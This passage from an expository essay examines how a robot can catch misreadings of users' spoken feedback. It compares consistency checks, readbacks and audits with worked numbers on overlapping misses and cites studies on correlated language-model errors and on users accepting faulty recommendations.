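Suppose that 100 of 1,000 readings are wrong, and that a consistency check alone would catch 50 of them and a readback alone would catch 60. If the two checks miss cases independently, the readback catches 30 of the 50 misreadings that pass the consistency check, and 20 remain. But the 40 misreadings that the readback misses could all be among those 50. In that case, the readback catches only 10 of the 50, and 40 remain, as many as with the readback alone.

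The number left after two checks is

misreadings × share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

Testing each check separately doesn't give the last figure. In this example, it is 40 percent if the misses are independent and 80 percent if they overlap completely, even though the readback catches 60 percent of all misreadings either way.

All four checks are likely to miss a confident, plausible misreading, because it would be right for most people. If most people who say "Not so close!" to a robot mean that it is too close to them, a language model may give that reading a confidence of 0.9, even when this user means something else. A conformal threshold then leaves only one option, so the robot doesn't ask. Rewording the remark produces the same reading. The readback, "I'll keep the cup farther from you", sounds considerate, and a busy user may agree to it. An auditor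 who would have used the remark the way most people do marks the reading as correct.

Language models make many errors of this kind, in which the model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger models made fewer errors that varied between runs than smaller models did, but at least as many repeated errors. All four types of detector in the study performed poorly on the repeated errors. Adding evidence from a second model's internal activity improved detection considerably, because different models often repeated different errors.

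Other evidence suggests that a second model may repeat the first one's mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so cross-checks between better models may be less independent.

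The legal results also suggest how to use a second model. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but a vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives. A robot could instead treat disagreement between models as a reason to ask the user, though with 15 models it would have to ask very often.

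People's misses can also overlap. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people judged an assistant's recommendations for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. Language models had written the recommendations in advance. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences; the researchers had drafted these questions with GPT-5. Two of every three recommendations broke a stated requirement. For example, a person who needed the lock within a week and had chosen to install it herself might get a plan that let her install it but had it arrive in two weeks.

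| | No questions first | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 s | 55 s |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions accepted 60 percent of faulty recommendations when the fault was in a part they had answered a question about, and 43 percent when it was elsewhere. They also named the fault less often when a question had covered that part (23 percent, compared with 37 percent).

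The questions may have made people feel understood and so check less. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, since the recommendations followed their answers. People named the fault less often overall (30 percent, down from 38), but the drop wasn't statistically significant. A robot that asks a question and then reads back the outcome could still have the same problem. If the user has just answered "From the laptop", she may also accept "I'll keep all dishes a metre from the laptop from now on", though she never mentioned other dishes or a metre. The readback should draw her attention to the parts that her answer didn't settle.

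### A staged design

A developer can limit interruptions by running the automatic checks first. A program compares the model's reading of the feedback with the user's push and with the model's readings of reworded versions of the feedback. If these conflict, or if a conformal threshold leaves several options, the robot asks the user a short question. Otherwise, it repeats the reading to the user only if the reading is consequential or lasting, such as a rule about hot liquids or a note for permanent memory. Auditors then review a random sample of all readings, including those that passed every check.

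The earlier example shows how much of the user's attention this might save. Suppose the consistency check also flags 80 of the 900 correct readings, so the robot asks 130 questions in all. Of the 870 readings that pass, 50 are wrong. If a fifth of all readings are consequential and misreadings are spread evenly, the robot reads back 174 of the 870.

| Per 1,000 remarks | Read back everything | Staged design |
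|---|---|---|
| Interruptions | 1,000 | 304 |
| User's time | 117 min | 31 min |
| Consequential misreadings left, of 20 | 8 | 4 to 8 |
| Minor misreadings left, of 80 | 32 | 40 |

The range depends on how much the misses overlap. Even in the worse case, the staged design lets through no more of the consequential misreadings and takes about a quarter of the user's time. It lets through more of the minor ones, which she may notice and correct when she sees the arm move.

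These figures assume that she answers every question correctly. If 15 percent of her answers are wrong, as in the product searches, about 8 of the 50 flagged misreadings remain uncorrected and 12 correct readings become wrong. Unnecessary questions can therefore introduce errors as well as annoy her.

Audits show how often confident readings are wrong, which sets the lowest value of p. Randomly chosen audit cases can also serve as new calibration data. If too many misreadings get through, developers can make the robot ask more readily. To measure the overlap, auditors have to find misreadings that passed the consistency check and see how many of them the user approved in a readback. In the example, only ten such misreadings reach a readback in 1,000 remarks. At five remarks a day, collecting that many takes 200 days, so developers would have to pool data from many homes.

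Several systems combine two or more of these checks, but none tests the whole design on feedback that a robot learns from. *ClarifyGPT* (2023) has a language model write several programs for one request, runs them all on the same inputs and groups them by their outputs. If the outputs are identical, it treats the request as clear. Otherwise, it gives the model one program from each group and asks it to write a question about how the programs differ. According to *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025), this raised GPT-4's score on a set of short programming tasks from 70.96 to 80.80 percent.

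The system by Sundarsingh and colleagues, described earlier, consults a second model before it asks the user. If the two models have no option in common, or the user sees that the right option is missing, the translation stops. But if the only option the models share is wrong, the system accepts it without asking her.

Wang and colleagues combine back-translation with repeated runs. They measured how often each method gave a wrong formula a more suspicious score than a right one; guessing would do so 50 percent of the time. For signal temporal logic formulas written by GPT-5.2, repeated runs did so 65.5 percent of the time and back-translation 63.4 percent. For formulas in a spatial logic written by a specially trained Llama model, both reached about 87 percent. The researchers report that the two methods miss different errors and work better together.

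Even so, the combination accepted only about 35 percent of the formulas in the test described earlier. Under the same 10 percent limit, the system could have accepted 20 percent by picking at random and 60 percent with a perfect score.

*ReLI* (2025) turns spoken or written commands in many languages into robot actions. It lets the user approve or reject a plan before the robot carries it out, particularly when the task is long or safety-critical. This is similar to the readback stage, except that the user approves a plan rather than a lasting change to a reward.

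### Confirming often or correcting later

The best argument for reading back every remark is that selective checks miss confident misreadings. When the model's confidence is high and its repeated readings agree, the user can object only if the system reads the remark back regardless. This takes her little time, and in the experiment by Mannem and colleagues a short question barely affected what people remembered. Reading back every remark also keeps errors out of permanent memory, where they can spread to other tasks.

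Letting the robot learn first can help because behaviour is often easier to judge than a sentence. The user can watch the arm for two seconds instead of imagining what a new speed setting means, and if it's wrong, she can say so or press a button. This works only if the robot keeps its old weights and the error shows in time. The gap on the FLEX desk, for instance, didn't show until the laptop was gone.

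Whether to read back every interpretation or only the consequential ones depends largely on whether frequent readbacks make people less attentive. Suppose that a user who hears a readback after every remark catches 40 percent of all misreadings, while a user who hears only the consequential readbacks catches 70 percent of the consequential misreadings. With 20 consequential misreadings and 80 minor ones, the first user catches 8 consequential and 32 minor, and the second catches 14 consequential and no minor ones. Selective readbacks prevent more harm if a consequential misreading is more than about five times as bad as a minor one. In the earlier example, misreading the hot-liquid rule was 240 times as bad as misreading the speed setting.

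However, the drop from 70 to 40 percent is invented, and none of these studies measured the actual drop. If the user's attention doesn't fall at all, hearing every readback lets her catch the same 14 consequential misreadings plus 56 minor ones, and takes about half a minute of her day.
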